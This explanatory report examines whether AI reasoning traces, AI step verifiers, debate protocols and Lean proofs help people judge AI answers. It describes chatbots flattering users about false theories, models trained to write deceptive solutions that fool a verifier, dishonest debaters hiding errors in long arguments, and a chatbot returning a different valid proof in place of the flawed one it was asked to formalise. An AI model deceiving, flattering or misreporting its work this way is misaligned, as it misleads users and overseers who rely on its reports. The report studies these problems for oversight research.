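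The argument assumes that a model needs the meaning of the text and not just the extra computation that writing it allows, which isn't always true. In 2024 researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told Quanta that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful. Pavel Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and NYU, doubts that the usual training rewards faithful traces. Still, the experiment with unrelated traces suggests that general models do rely on the meaning of what they write, so I think this reply is the stronger of the two for long calculations.

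Neither reply shows that a model's written reasoning is a ground for believing an unchecked answer. If the model needs its written steps to reach the answer, a mistake in one of them will make the answer wrong.

### What traces do to readers

People who read a trace without checking it might still use it to judge when to trust the model. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) expected this and predicted that people would solve more problems with any kind of trace than without one. In a preregistered study, 559 people worked on ten reasoning problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from an AI model that answered exactly five correctly. One group saw only the model's answers. Another saw a summary of the reasoning with each answer. The third had to read the full trace before pressing a button to reveal the answer.

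| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summaries raised trust but not scores. People who read full traces did worse than both other groups but thought they had done just as well. In all three groups, the number of problems people thought they had solved was almost unrelated to the number they had actually solved.

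The comparison between answers and summaries is fair, because both groups used GPT-5. The full traces came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's are hidden. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but the group that saw full traces also had the extra button to deal with, so the length of the traces may not be the only reason for its poor result.

Participants could in principle have solved these problems themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people can't. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer,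 and others also saw a reasoning trace, a summary, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The paper's figures imply the following rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
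| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The pooled figures seem more favourable to traces, since people who read them judged 60 per cent of the answers correctly, the same as people who read both sides. With about 25 people in each group, a difference of six or seven points from the group that saw no explanation could easily be chance. The more striking result is how little anything helped, since a ratio of 1.4 raises an even chance only to 58 per cent.

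People who saw the presentation with both sides did accept the fewest wrong answers. This format resembles the built-in opponent of a proof, except that the model supplies both the argument and the objections, and the reader can't tell which is better.

A single sentence about confidence can affect whether people accept an AI model's answer as much as the quality of its reasoning does. In Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Seeing the Reasoning*, 68 people checked simple factual claims with an AI model's help, and the researchers varied the reasoning shown with the answer. When the question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, one version correctly said that Miami is in Florida, while another said that it is in California but still gave the right answer. People accepted 94 per cent of answers with correct reasoning and 86 per cent of those with flawed reasoning, a difference of 8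 points. The difference was 12 points between reasoning that ended with a line such as "I am confident in my reasoning" (96 per cent accepted) and reasoning that ended with a line expressing doubt (84 per cent).

Accepting the answer about Miami despite the flawed reasoning is reasonable, because most people know where Miami is. The effect of the added line is more worrying, because a model can produce such a line as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one. Participants said they read the reasoning mainly to check it, and several distrusted an answer when they noticed that the reasoning contradicted it. They could notice this because they could follow the steps.

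The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve people's decisions only if they let people verify the AI system's answer. This would account for much of the pattern. The engineering questions were too hard for their readers, so whatever came with the answer could make it sound better but could hardly show them that it was right. Readers could easily verify the answer to the Miami question with or without an explanation. Explanations can help most when a reader could not have found the answer but can follow a check of it, as with Cole's factors.

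Raw traces are poorly suited to this, because nobody writes them for a reader. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) trained models on several kinds of trace. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 improved the models' accuracy the most, but people rated them the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read. People found summaries and later explanations of the same traces easier to follow, but on the evidence above, that doesn't make the summaries and explanations more accurate.

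### The unit-distance proof

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For three points the answer is three, since they can form a triangle with sides one unit long. A fourth point can form a second triangle on one of those sides, so that five of the six pairs are one unit apart. It is difficult to determine how fast the largest possible number grows as n increases. According to Quanta, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved this unit-distance problem in May 2026.

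When the magazine's writer asked whether the model had used anything outside its chain of thought, such as the proof assistant Lean, Bubeck replied that there was no mystery. "We have released the chain of thought," he said, and anyone could look at it. OpenAI had actually released a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought, which two human experts had produced with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model.

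A reader of this summary has to trust the original trace, which may not have been faithful, and the choices the experts and Codex made about what to keep and how to word it. Readers can't tell from the published text how many false starts were dropped or how much the rest was tidied. Bubeck also said that the model reasons "like a human would", but a text that two humans have rewritten is weak evidence for that.

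None of this affects the proof. Mathematicians could check it as they would anyone else's, and if each step follows from the one before, it doesn't matter whether the summary describes the search correctly. Similarly, Cole's readers could multiply his factors whatever they thought of his story about the Sundays. The summary might still suggest how to attack a related problem, or help people guess which problems the model could solve next. But those are questions about the model, and to answer them one would want the raw trace and some evidence that it was faithful.

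Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out that people will also want to use these models where results are harder to check cleanly. She told Quanta that one wants "the right answer for the right reason", and not just in fields such as mathematics. A model that has been right for bad reasons may fail on the next problem without warning. A correct proof can't rule that out, because it establishes only one theorem.

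### Breakthroughs that probably aren't real

Experts read the unit-distance proof, but other people have spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot and become convinced that they have made a major discovery, with nobody but the chatbot to check it. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, addresses these people. The typical theory is in physics, mathematics, AI or the study of consciousness, and often combines several of these. Its author has not published in the field, and it uses words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent". The chatbot has usually helped with the mathematics or the code and called the work important. It may also have told the author that their doubts show how sound the theory is.

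Someone who has developed a theory with a chatbot has pages of fluent reasoning, a feeling of insight, and agreement from a seemingly knowledgeable second party. But if the chatbot would have praised a false theory just as warmly, its agreement is weak evidence for the theory, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The more the user has revealed what they hope to hear, the more likely it is that the chatbot would have praised a false theory too.

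The post proposes three tests, beginning with the easiest. The project's author should give a written summary to a different, up-to-date model, on a new account with no memory of earlier conversations, and ask for a critical analysis that covers whether the mathematics is correct and whether the project is valid and new. The suggested prompt doesn't mention whose work it is, because models tend to reassure people about their own ideas. The author should decide beforehand how much weight to give the verdict, and should not take a bad one back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

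This is a sensible first step, but the post gives no figures for how often a new model catches a bad theory or wrongly rejects a good one. Two models trained on similar texts may also miss the same errors, so the second model's approval is weaker evidence than its disapproval.

The second test is a specific numerical prediction. The author should register it publicly, then run an experiment that would disprove the theory if it is false. If the theory passes, the author should write the shortest, plainest account they can, link to the data, and politely ask experts for comments. At this stage, how the idea arose no longer matters. According to the post, ideas are valid or invalid "based on their content", and a chatbot's involvement is no reason to dismiss one.

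Some readers thought the second test too rigid. One commenter pointed out that scientists do good work without a hypothesis or an experiment, for example when they build instruments or find a simpler explanation of known results. He preferred to ask whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The post's author largely agreed but kept the test, fearing that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. Another commenter doubted that many such people exist. The post links to a newspaper report of one case and to a page of rejected submissions, which show that there are such people but not how common they are.

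According to a footnote, the second test doesn't apply to pure mathematics, which has no experiment to run, and mathematicians will need feedback from someone better qualified to advise them. For an amateur with a new theory of numbers, the closest equivalent to a registered experiment is probably a small result that a stranger can check without reading the theory, such as the factors of a number nobody else has factorised.

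## Does checking AI reasoning step by step catch its errors?

Someone who can't judge an AI model's derivation can ask another model to check it. A step verifier is a program, now usually an AI model, that judges whether each step of a derivation is correct. Developers use step verifiers to train models and to choose the best of several attempts at a problem, but a verifier's approval could also help a reader decide whether to believe a result. How much it helps depends on how often the verifier misses wrong steps and rejects correct ones.

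Comparing a model's final answer with a known answer is much easier than checking each step, but it passes solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. It also can't be used on a proof, which has no final answer to compare. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) instead checks every step and scores the solution 1 if none contains an error and 0 otherwise.

### How a step verifier learns

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a verifier that estimates the probability that a new step is correct, and they scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. They then had a model attempt each test problem many times and kept the highest-scoring attempt, which was right on 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent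 when they used a verifier trained only on whether final answers were correct.

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so later researchers found ways to label steps automatically. A common method is to have a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. A verifier trained on these labels learns to predict whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. Many researchers have therefore turned to general models that write a critique of each step before giving a verdict.

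Kirchner and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained the model that writes the solutions as well as the verifier. In their prover–verifier games, a large model sometimes had to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it. As training went on, people working under time pressure became more accurate at judging the honest solutions and less accurate at judging the deceptive ones. Training a model to persuade a verifier can therefore make its reasoning easier for people to check or its errors harder to see, depending on what the model is rewarded for.

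### Missed errors and false alarms

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested 29 verifiers on 200 solutions that three leading models of the time had written to 80 recent competition problems. Most of the problems called for open-ended answers such as proofs. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 42 per cent of them wrong. They graded strictly and also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake.

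For each verifier, the researchers published two different averages of its success rates on right and wrong steps. Both rates can be calculated from these averages, assuming each verifier did better on right steps, which fits the general pattern the researchers describe. The last column is the share of right steps that passed divided by the share of wrong steps that passed.

| Verifier | Wrong steps missed | Right steps rejected | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
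|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38% | 5% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% | 1.1 |

The weakest verifiers approved nearly everything, so their approval gave little reason to trust what they had checked. GPT-5 was the best of the group, but about one in seven of the steps it approved was wrong. It did better on whole solutions, with an average success rate of 90 per cent, because a verifier can reject a bad solution without finding every bad step in it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably miss fewer errors.

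Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open verifiers, accepted both steps. Readers make the same kind of mistake when they fill in a missing premise without noticing.

When the verifier gpt-oss-20B judged each solution quickly up to 16 times and the majority verdict was used, it did little better than when it judged once. This is what one would expect if the repeated judgements missed the same errors. Letting the model write more before its verdict raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100.

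Pandit and colleagues also tested whether looking at each step separately helps a verifier find the first error in a solution. They had 23 models do the task in two ways, by naming the first wrong step directly and by labelling every step as right or wrong. Labelling every step raised the scores of 12 models and lowered those of the other 11. GPT-5 rose from 70 to 76 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52 to 63, while Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45 to 34. The researchers suggest that the instruction to label every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps only if the model is good enough to judge the steps.

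To force that closer inspection, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has a model rewrite each step of a proof in more detail. The model must list what the step takes from the proof itself and from outside results, and which routine rules it uses. Each outside result needs a citation or a proof. To call a step flawed, the model must point to a specific false statement or bad inference, then check whether the objection is just a quibble. If it can neither verify a step nor find a flaw, the step stays open, and after five rounds without progress the method rejects the proof.

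Sun tested step-by-step checking on 21 proofs whose correctness experts had already settled, mostly from FirstProof, a challenge of research-level questions. Ordinary checking of the whole proof caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The other two made false mathematics look rigorous in areas where the model's knowledge was weak. The step-by-step method caught all ten but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. In one of these, the author assumed that a certain group was "linear", as specialists in that field normally do. The model had learned only the general definition, which doesn't guarantee linearity, and did not accept the assumption.

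Catching ten out of ten invalid proofs is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a method that misses a quarter of them would still catch ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The false rejections are less of a problem if readers know what a rejection means. In Sun's method, it can mean that the model found an error or only that it could not fill in a step, and an author can often fix the second problem by adding a sentence.

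*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats a verifier's overall tendency to accept or reject steps as adjustable. The best setting depends on the use. A mathematician looking for ideas may not mind a few bad proofs, while an engineer who will build on the result should prefer a stricter verifier, even if it often rejects good ones.

### Trying to refute the main claims

Checking every step takes a lot of computation, and most steps in a long reasoning trace are routine. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for problems with a single final answer that checks only a few claims from each attempt.

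A model first attempts the problem 32 times. After each attempt it lists five intermediate claims that its answer depends on, such as that a certain number is prime. The same model then receives the problem and the five claims, without the rest of the attempt, and looks for a decisive flaw in each. It might find a counterexample, a missing condition, or two claims that contradict each other. The attempt gets a weight of

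weight = (share of claims not refuted)^5

An attempt has a weight of 1 if the model refutes none of its claims. If the model refutes one claim, the weight falls to 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and if it refutes two, to about 0.08. The method adds up the weights behind each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total. Suppose five attempts agree on a wrong answer and three on the right one. If the model refutes one claim in each of the five and none in the three, the method chooses the right answer, which has a total weight of 3, compared with about 1.6 for the wrong one.

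The usual alternative is to make 64 attempts and take the most common answer, which uses the same number of requests to the model. The table compares the two methods on four sets of hard problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and gives the range for each model.

| Model | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in text generated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | +7.1 to +12.1 | +22% to +48% |
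| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.4 to +4.7 | −36% to −40% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.4 to +5.0 | −22% to −24% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 to +2.6 | 0% to −15% |

The smallest model gained the most accuracy but wrote more. The two GPT-OSS models mostly gained a little accuracy while writing much less. Qwen had less room to improve because its most common answer was already right more than 90 per cent of the time on three of the four sets.

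The improvement came from trying to refute the claims. Having to list them made GPT-OSS-20B worse at solving the problems, by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Weighting the same 32 attempts by how well their claims survived then raised accuracy by 4.5 to 7 points over a simple vote. The method can only choose among answers that the attempts reached. When the most common answer was wrong but at least one attempt had found the right one, it chose the right answer about 37 per cent of the time.

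Xu and colleagues argue that refuting is easier than solving because a solution needs every step to be right, while a refutation needs only one flaw. They call this a working assumption, not a general law. They also stress that a claim's survival means only that the model failed to refute it. A model that lacks the knowledge to solve a problem may also lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with a claim about it. The experiments score only final answers, so they don't show how many false claims survived or how many true ones the model wrongly rejected.

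### When each part looks right

Some errors are hard to find by checking each piece separately, because each piece is fine but the combination is wrong. In a medical example from *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a doctor prescribes fludarabine to an elderly patient with a form of leukaemia, at 120 milligrams per square metre of body surface daily for 14 days. Fludarabine is a standard drug for this disease, so checking the drug against the diagnosis reveals no error. But the standard course is 25 milligrams per square metre daily for five days, and the prescribed one would be severely toxic. Asked in the ordinary way whether the treatment should help, a model matched the drug to the disease and said it should.

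Jullien and colleagues built a system in which one model identifies the kind of reasoning a problem needs, a second solves it, a third verifies the solution's facts and logic, and a fourth makes corrections. They tested it on 80 short problems of four kinds, which asked whether a treatment had caused an outcome, whether a combination of drug, dose and patient made sense, which of several conflicting pieces of evidence to believe, and how serious a risk was. According to their text, combinations were the hardest to verify, with accuracy between 20 and 60 per cent, while questions about causes and risks were the easiest.

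They also report that verifiers often exceeded 70 per cent accuracy where solvers fell below 50, and conclude that models recognise bad reasoning more reliably than they avoid it. Their tables do not support this. The system's final accuracy is below 50 per cent in eight results, and the verifier's reported accuracy reaches 70 in only one of them. The verifiers' figures are also identical to those given elsewhere for the solvers' first answers, so they may not measure verification at all. The corrected answers are never more accurate than the first ones. Combinations are plausibly the hardest to check, and the fludarabine example shows why, but the study is poor evidence of how well models check them.

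Choosing how finely to divide a text into facts for checking raises a similar problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods. One that produced about 23 claims on average and another that produced fewer than two both scored 66 out of 100 for accuracy. The paper's own method produced about eight and scored 72. Very small claims can lose the context needed to understand them, while large ones can mix true statements with false. The methods used different models and training, so the number of claims may not account for the whole difference.

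### A conversation as a proof

None of these verifiers is guaranteed to be right. Their error rates are averages over a set of problems, and a deceptive model could look for the cases in which a verifier fails. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ask when a person could be sure of catching a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. They adapt interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it, as in the coin-tossing protocol for the secret square root. Here the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a person who tires and makes mistakes.

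Suppose a model draws up a conference timetable and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the timetable must meet, for example that no speaker is in two rooms at once. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the timetable has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so with 100 requirements each check has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The model's answers cannot lower that chance, as long as she compares the entries correctly.

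The organiser keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that she performs the check correctly. After each pass,

new score = old score ÷ [1 − c(1 − q)]

She accepts the claim if the score reaches 20, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time first. A false claim then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of acceptance, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far. The number in square brackets is the highest chance that a false claim passes, so a pass raises the score by just enough to make up for the risk of losing everything. For a false claim, the score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching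 £20.

For the timetable, q is 0.99. If c is 0.9, each pass multiplies the score by only about 1.009, and the organiser needs more than 300 passes to reach 20. Checking all 100 requirements would be quicker.

The method works much better when each check has a good chance of catching an error. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. A person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five such checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a right one at least 91 per cent of the time. Multiplying the tables directly would accept a wrong product up to 6.2 per cent of the time, because a person has more chances to make a mistake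 in a long calculation.

These numbers depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If the direct multiplication were half as demanding, a person doing it would accept a wrong product at most 3.4 per cent of the time. More checks are not always better, because the model or the person could make a mistake in each one that leads to a true claim being rejected. In another example, a reviewer who wants to accept a false claim at most 10 per cent of the time and reject a true one at most 20 per cent of the time can use any number of checks from 2 to 11.

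The guarantee is only as reliable as the values used for q and c. For the timetable and the tables, q follows from the structure of the task. But a literary judgement has no agreed list of requirements to pick from, and in many scientific disputes nobody knows the chance that a given question would expose an error. The value of c must hold at every point in the conversation, even if the model gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse, and an average success rate from a group of volunteers would not establish that. Promising that true claims will usually pass also requires a lower limit on how often the model answers adequately.

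Zhang and colleagues also report conversations in which one AI model defended an answer and another questioned it. The questioning models did not follow the scoring rule, so these runs don't test the guarantee, but they do show how far a model's acceptance can be trusted without it. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder still. The table covers the four runs with enough data.

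| Defender and questioner | Questions | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

When Haiku checked Sonnet's answers on GPQA, its acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right, but on the harder questions it was no evidence at all. Haiku may not have known enough to ask about the parts that were wrong. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend GPQA answers that it had been told were wrong, Haiku accepted 12 of 198. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

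### Errors that nobody can find

In these conversations the questioner has to find the weak point alone. In another approach, called debate, a second AI model looks for it while arguing for the opposite answer. The second model picks a step it disputes, the first model breaks that step into smaller ones, and they repeat this until the disputed step is small enough for the judge to check without reading the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which both human and AI judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

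Debate assumes that an opponent who knows the argument is wrong can also find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano (2020) pointed out that this may be false. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and had encountered it in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but not know which step to attack, and questioning the dishonest debater won't help, because that debater doesn't know either.

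Cole's number illustrates this. Suppose someone in 1890 argues that 2^67 − 1 is prime. They divide the possible factors, up to the number's square root of about 12 billion, into a thousand equal ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. Only the claim about the sixteenth range is false, because that range contains the smaller of Cole's factors, 193,707,721. An opponent who trusts Lucas's calculations knows that at least one claim is false, but if he picks a range at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the false claim. If he challenges any other claim, the judge will find it correct.

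In this case the opponent can offer Lucas's test as an argument of his own, and a judge who follows it will believe him. But if that argument is also too long for the judge to follow, the judge has two long arguments for opposite conclusions, and neither side can find a fault in the other's. Simpson's counterexample left Voevodsky's colleagues in a similar position. If the judge rejected any argument that an opponent called wrong without saying where the error was, a dishonest opponent could defeat every long argument, including the correct ones.

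Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a different form of debate to deal with this. In prover–estimator debate, a prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover then disputes one of the estimates, saying whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check. The prover gains by showing that the estimates were badly wrong.

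In the example of the thousand ranges, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the claims are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. The estimator has therefore stopped the prover from establishing that the number is prime, even without finding the factor. The prover can object that the estimate for some range should be 100 per cent, but a correction of 0.1 points gains her almost nothing.

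An honest prover with a thousand necessary steps would fail in the same way. The guarantee therefore assumes that true claims have "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates are slightly off. An argument with several independent lines of support can be stable, but a long chain of necessary steps usually isn't, unless the estimates for its steps are extremely close to certainty. Nobody knows how many important claims have stable arguments. The result also assumes that the judge is right about the smallest questions and that both models play the game nearly as well as they can, which ordinary training may not achieve. Under these assumptions, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

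### Do people judge better in small steps?

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that check other models. Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews is still the most direct test of people, and it did not settle whether dividing an argument into more steps helps. Kirchner's experiment shows that people can learn to judge a model's solutions better when the model has practised writing for a weak verifier, but it changed how the solutions were written and did not compare small steps with large ones.

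A tool that marks suspicious steps might help people without making them judge every step from scratch. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built one called ReasonDiag, described in *When the Chain Breaks*. It splits a reasoning trace into sentences, works out which earlier sentences each one depends on, looks up factual claims on the web, and tests the logic with Z3, the program Ansari and Liza used on human derivations. It then draws a map of the trace with suspected errors in red, so a user can follow an error from where it began to the final answer.

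In 13 traces that people had labelled sentence by sentence, the tool found 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it marked were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66 per cent of the errors, and 43 per cent of the sentences it marked were wrong. Chen and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed errors, reasoning that a user can dismiss a false alarm faster than search a long trace for an error. This works only if users keep checking the marked sentences. After many false alarms they may start to ignore the marks, and a user who accepts every mark will reject a lot of correct reasoning.

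Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. One of them, a mathematics student, started from the final answer of a 97-step calculation and traced its error back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another participant, reading a trace about baseball statistics, noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without finding new evidence, so the later steps showed no sign of doubt.

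Participants rated the tool's help in locating errors at an average of 6.25 out of 7. But these ratings don't measure accuracy, and the study had no comparison group that read the plain text. The experiment with law-school problems showed that people's opinions of what helped them are a poor substitute for such a comparison.

Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment that would answer the question more directly. One group would review a claim all at once, a second would review it through small checks with the evidence laid out in advance, and a third would do the same checks but ask a model for the evidence as they went. All three would have the same tools and total time, including time spent deciding what to check. Comparing the first two groups would show whether small steps help people, and comparing the last two would show whether talking to the model adds anything.

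## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

An AI verifier can approve a wrong step, however finely it divides an argument. A proof assistant such as Lean is much stricter, so people who rely on one don't have to judge the steps themselves. They still have to trust the program, the axioms and the definitions, and know that the formal statement matches the claim they care about.

### How Lean checks a proof

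In Lean, a statement is a "type", which describes a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair containing a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. An author can therefore prove "if P and Q, then Q and P" by writing a function that reverses a pair. Lean works out the function's type and compares it with the statement. If the author forgot to reverse the pair, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

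Lean's kernel makes this comparison, and it is small enough for an expert to read. People seldom write proof objects by hand. They use commands called tactics, which run much larger programs to build the objects. One tactic, "ring", proves identities such as (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof object, the kernel rejects it. The kernel checks proofs written by AI models in the same way, so nobody has to trust the model about the steps. An error in the kernel could let an invalid proof through, so programmers have written separate checkers that can recheck the same proofs.

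The kernel also accepts axioms without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which few mathematicians would dispute. One of them lets an author pick an element from any nonempty collection. But authors can add other axioms, and someone who added "0 = 1" could prove anything. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file will still compile, with a warning. A Lean command lists every axiom that a proof depends on, including the one that "sorry" brings in. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) counts a Lean result as a proof only if this list contains nothing beyond the three standard axioms.

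Definitions need more care, because Lean's don't always match ordinary usage. Lean gives every expression a value, even where a textbook would call it undefined. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, and so is 3 − 5 in the natural numbers. Someone who doesn't know these conventions could misread a theorem that involves division or subtraction.

Even with familiar definitions, the formal statement may not be the one the author meant. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns students that a successful check can certify the wrong theorem. Suppose someone asks an AI model to formalise the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the model writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean would accept a proof of that statement, since there are infinitely many primes too. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives this example and argues that such mismatches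 are a serious weakness of proofs that AI models translate into Lean.

Such mismatches have already happened on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who looked at the results. One examined a book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalised, and could not find a single one without a fatal error. Another found that the system had proved exactly those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Meta had checked whether the translations kept the original meaning, but mostly by using other AI systems.

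People can review the statements and leave the proofs to the computer. Lean's developers do this for a benchmark they run, carefully reviewing each new problem before accepting it and using a program to verify the solutions. This division of labour works well when one short statement has a long proof, but it is less practical for a textbook with thousands of statements.

### A bad proof of a true statement

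Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the text. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, this claim:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They also gave it a "proof", which relied on factorising the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1)² equals −1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

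They asked the chatbot to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative if x ≥ −1, so the claim is true. But somebody who saw only that Lean had accepted "the proof" might think the original argument was correct, even though no line-by-line translation of it could have compiled.

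In another example, the text was correct but the Lean proof took a different route. The claim was that if A is a real symmetric matrix (a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped), the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is non-negative. The text converted A to a form with zeros off the diagonal, then added the squares of the diagonal entries. The Lean proof skipped the conversion and added the squares of all the original entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the text's method gives 3² + (−1)² = 10, and the Lean method gives 1² + 2² + 2² + 1² = 10.

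Eigner and colleagues have useful terms for these differences. A formalisation is statement-faithful if it establishes the same conclusion about the same objects from the same assumptions, with the same numbers. Words such as "every" and "some" must also come in the same order, because "every number has a larger number" is true but "some number is larger than every number" is false. If the claim takes for granted that something exists, the formalisation must address whether it does. A formalisation is argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. Both Lean proofs above appear to be statement-faithful, but neither is argument-faithful.

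Someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true needs a statement-faithful formalisation, but checking whether the written derivation is sound, perhaps to reuse one of its steps, requires an argument-faithful one.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer.

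On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the answer was yes. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then produced a Lean version in another 17 hours. OpenAI published the Lean version with a 166-page manuscript and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

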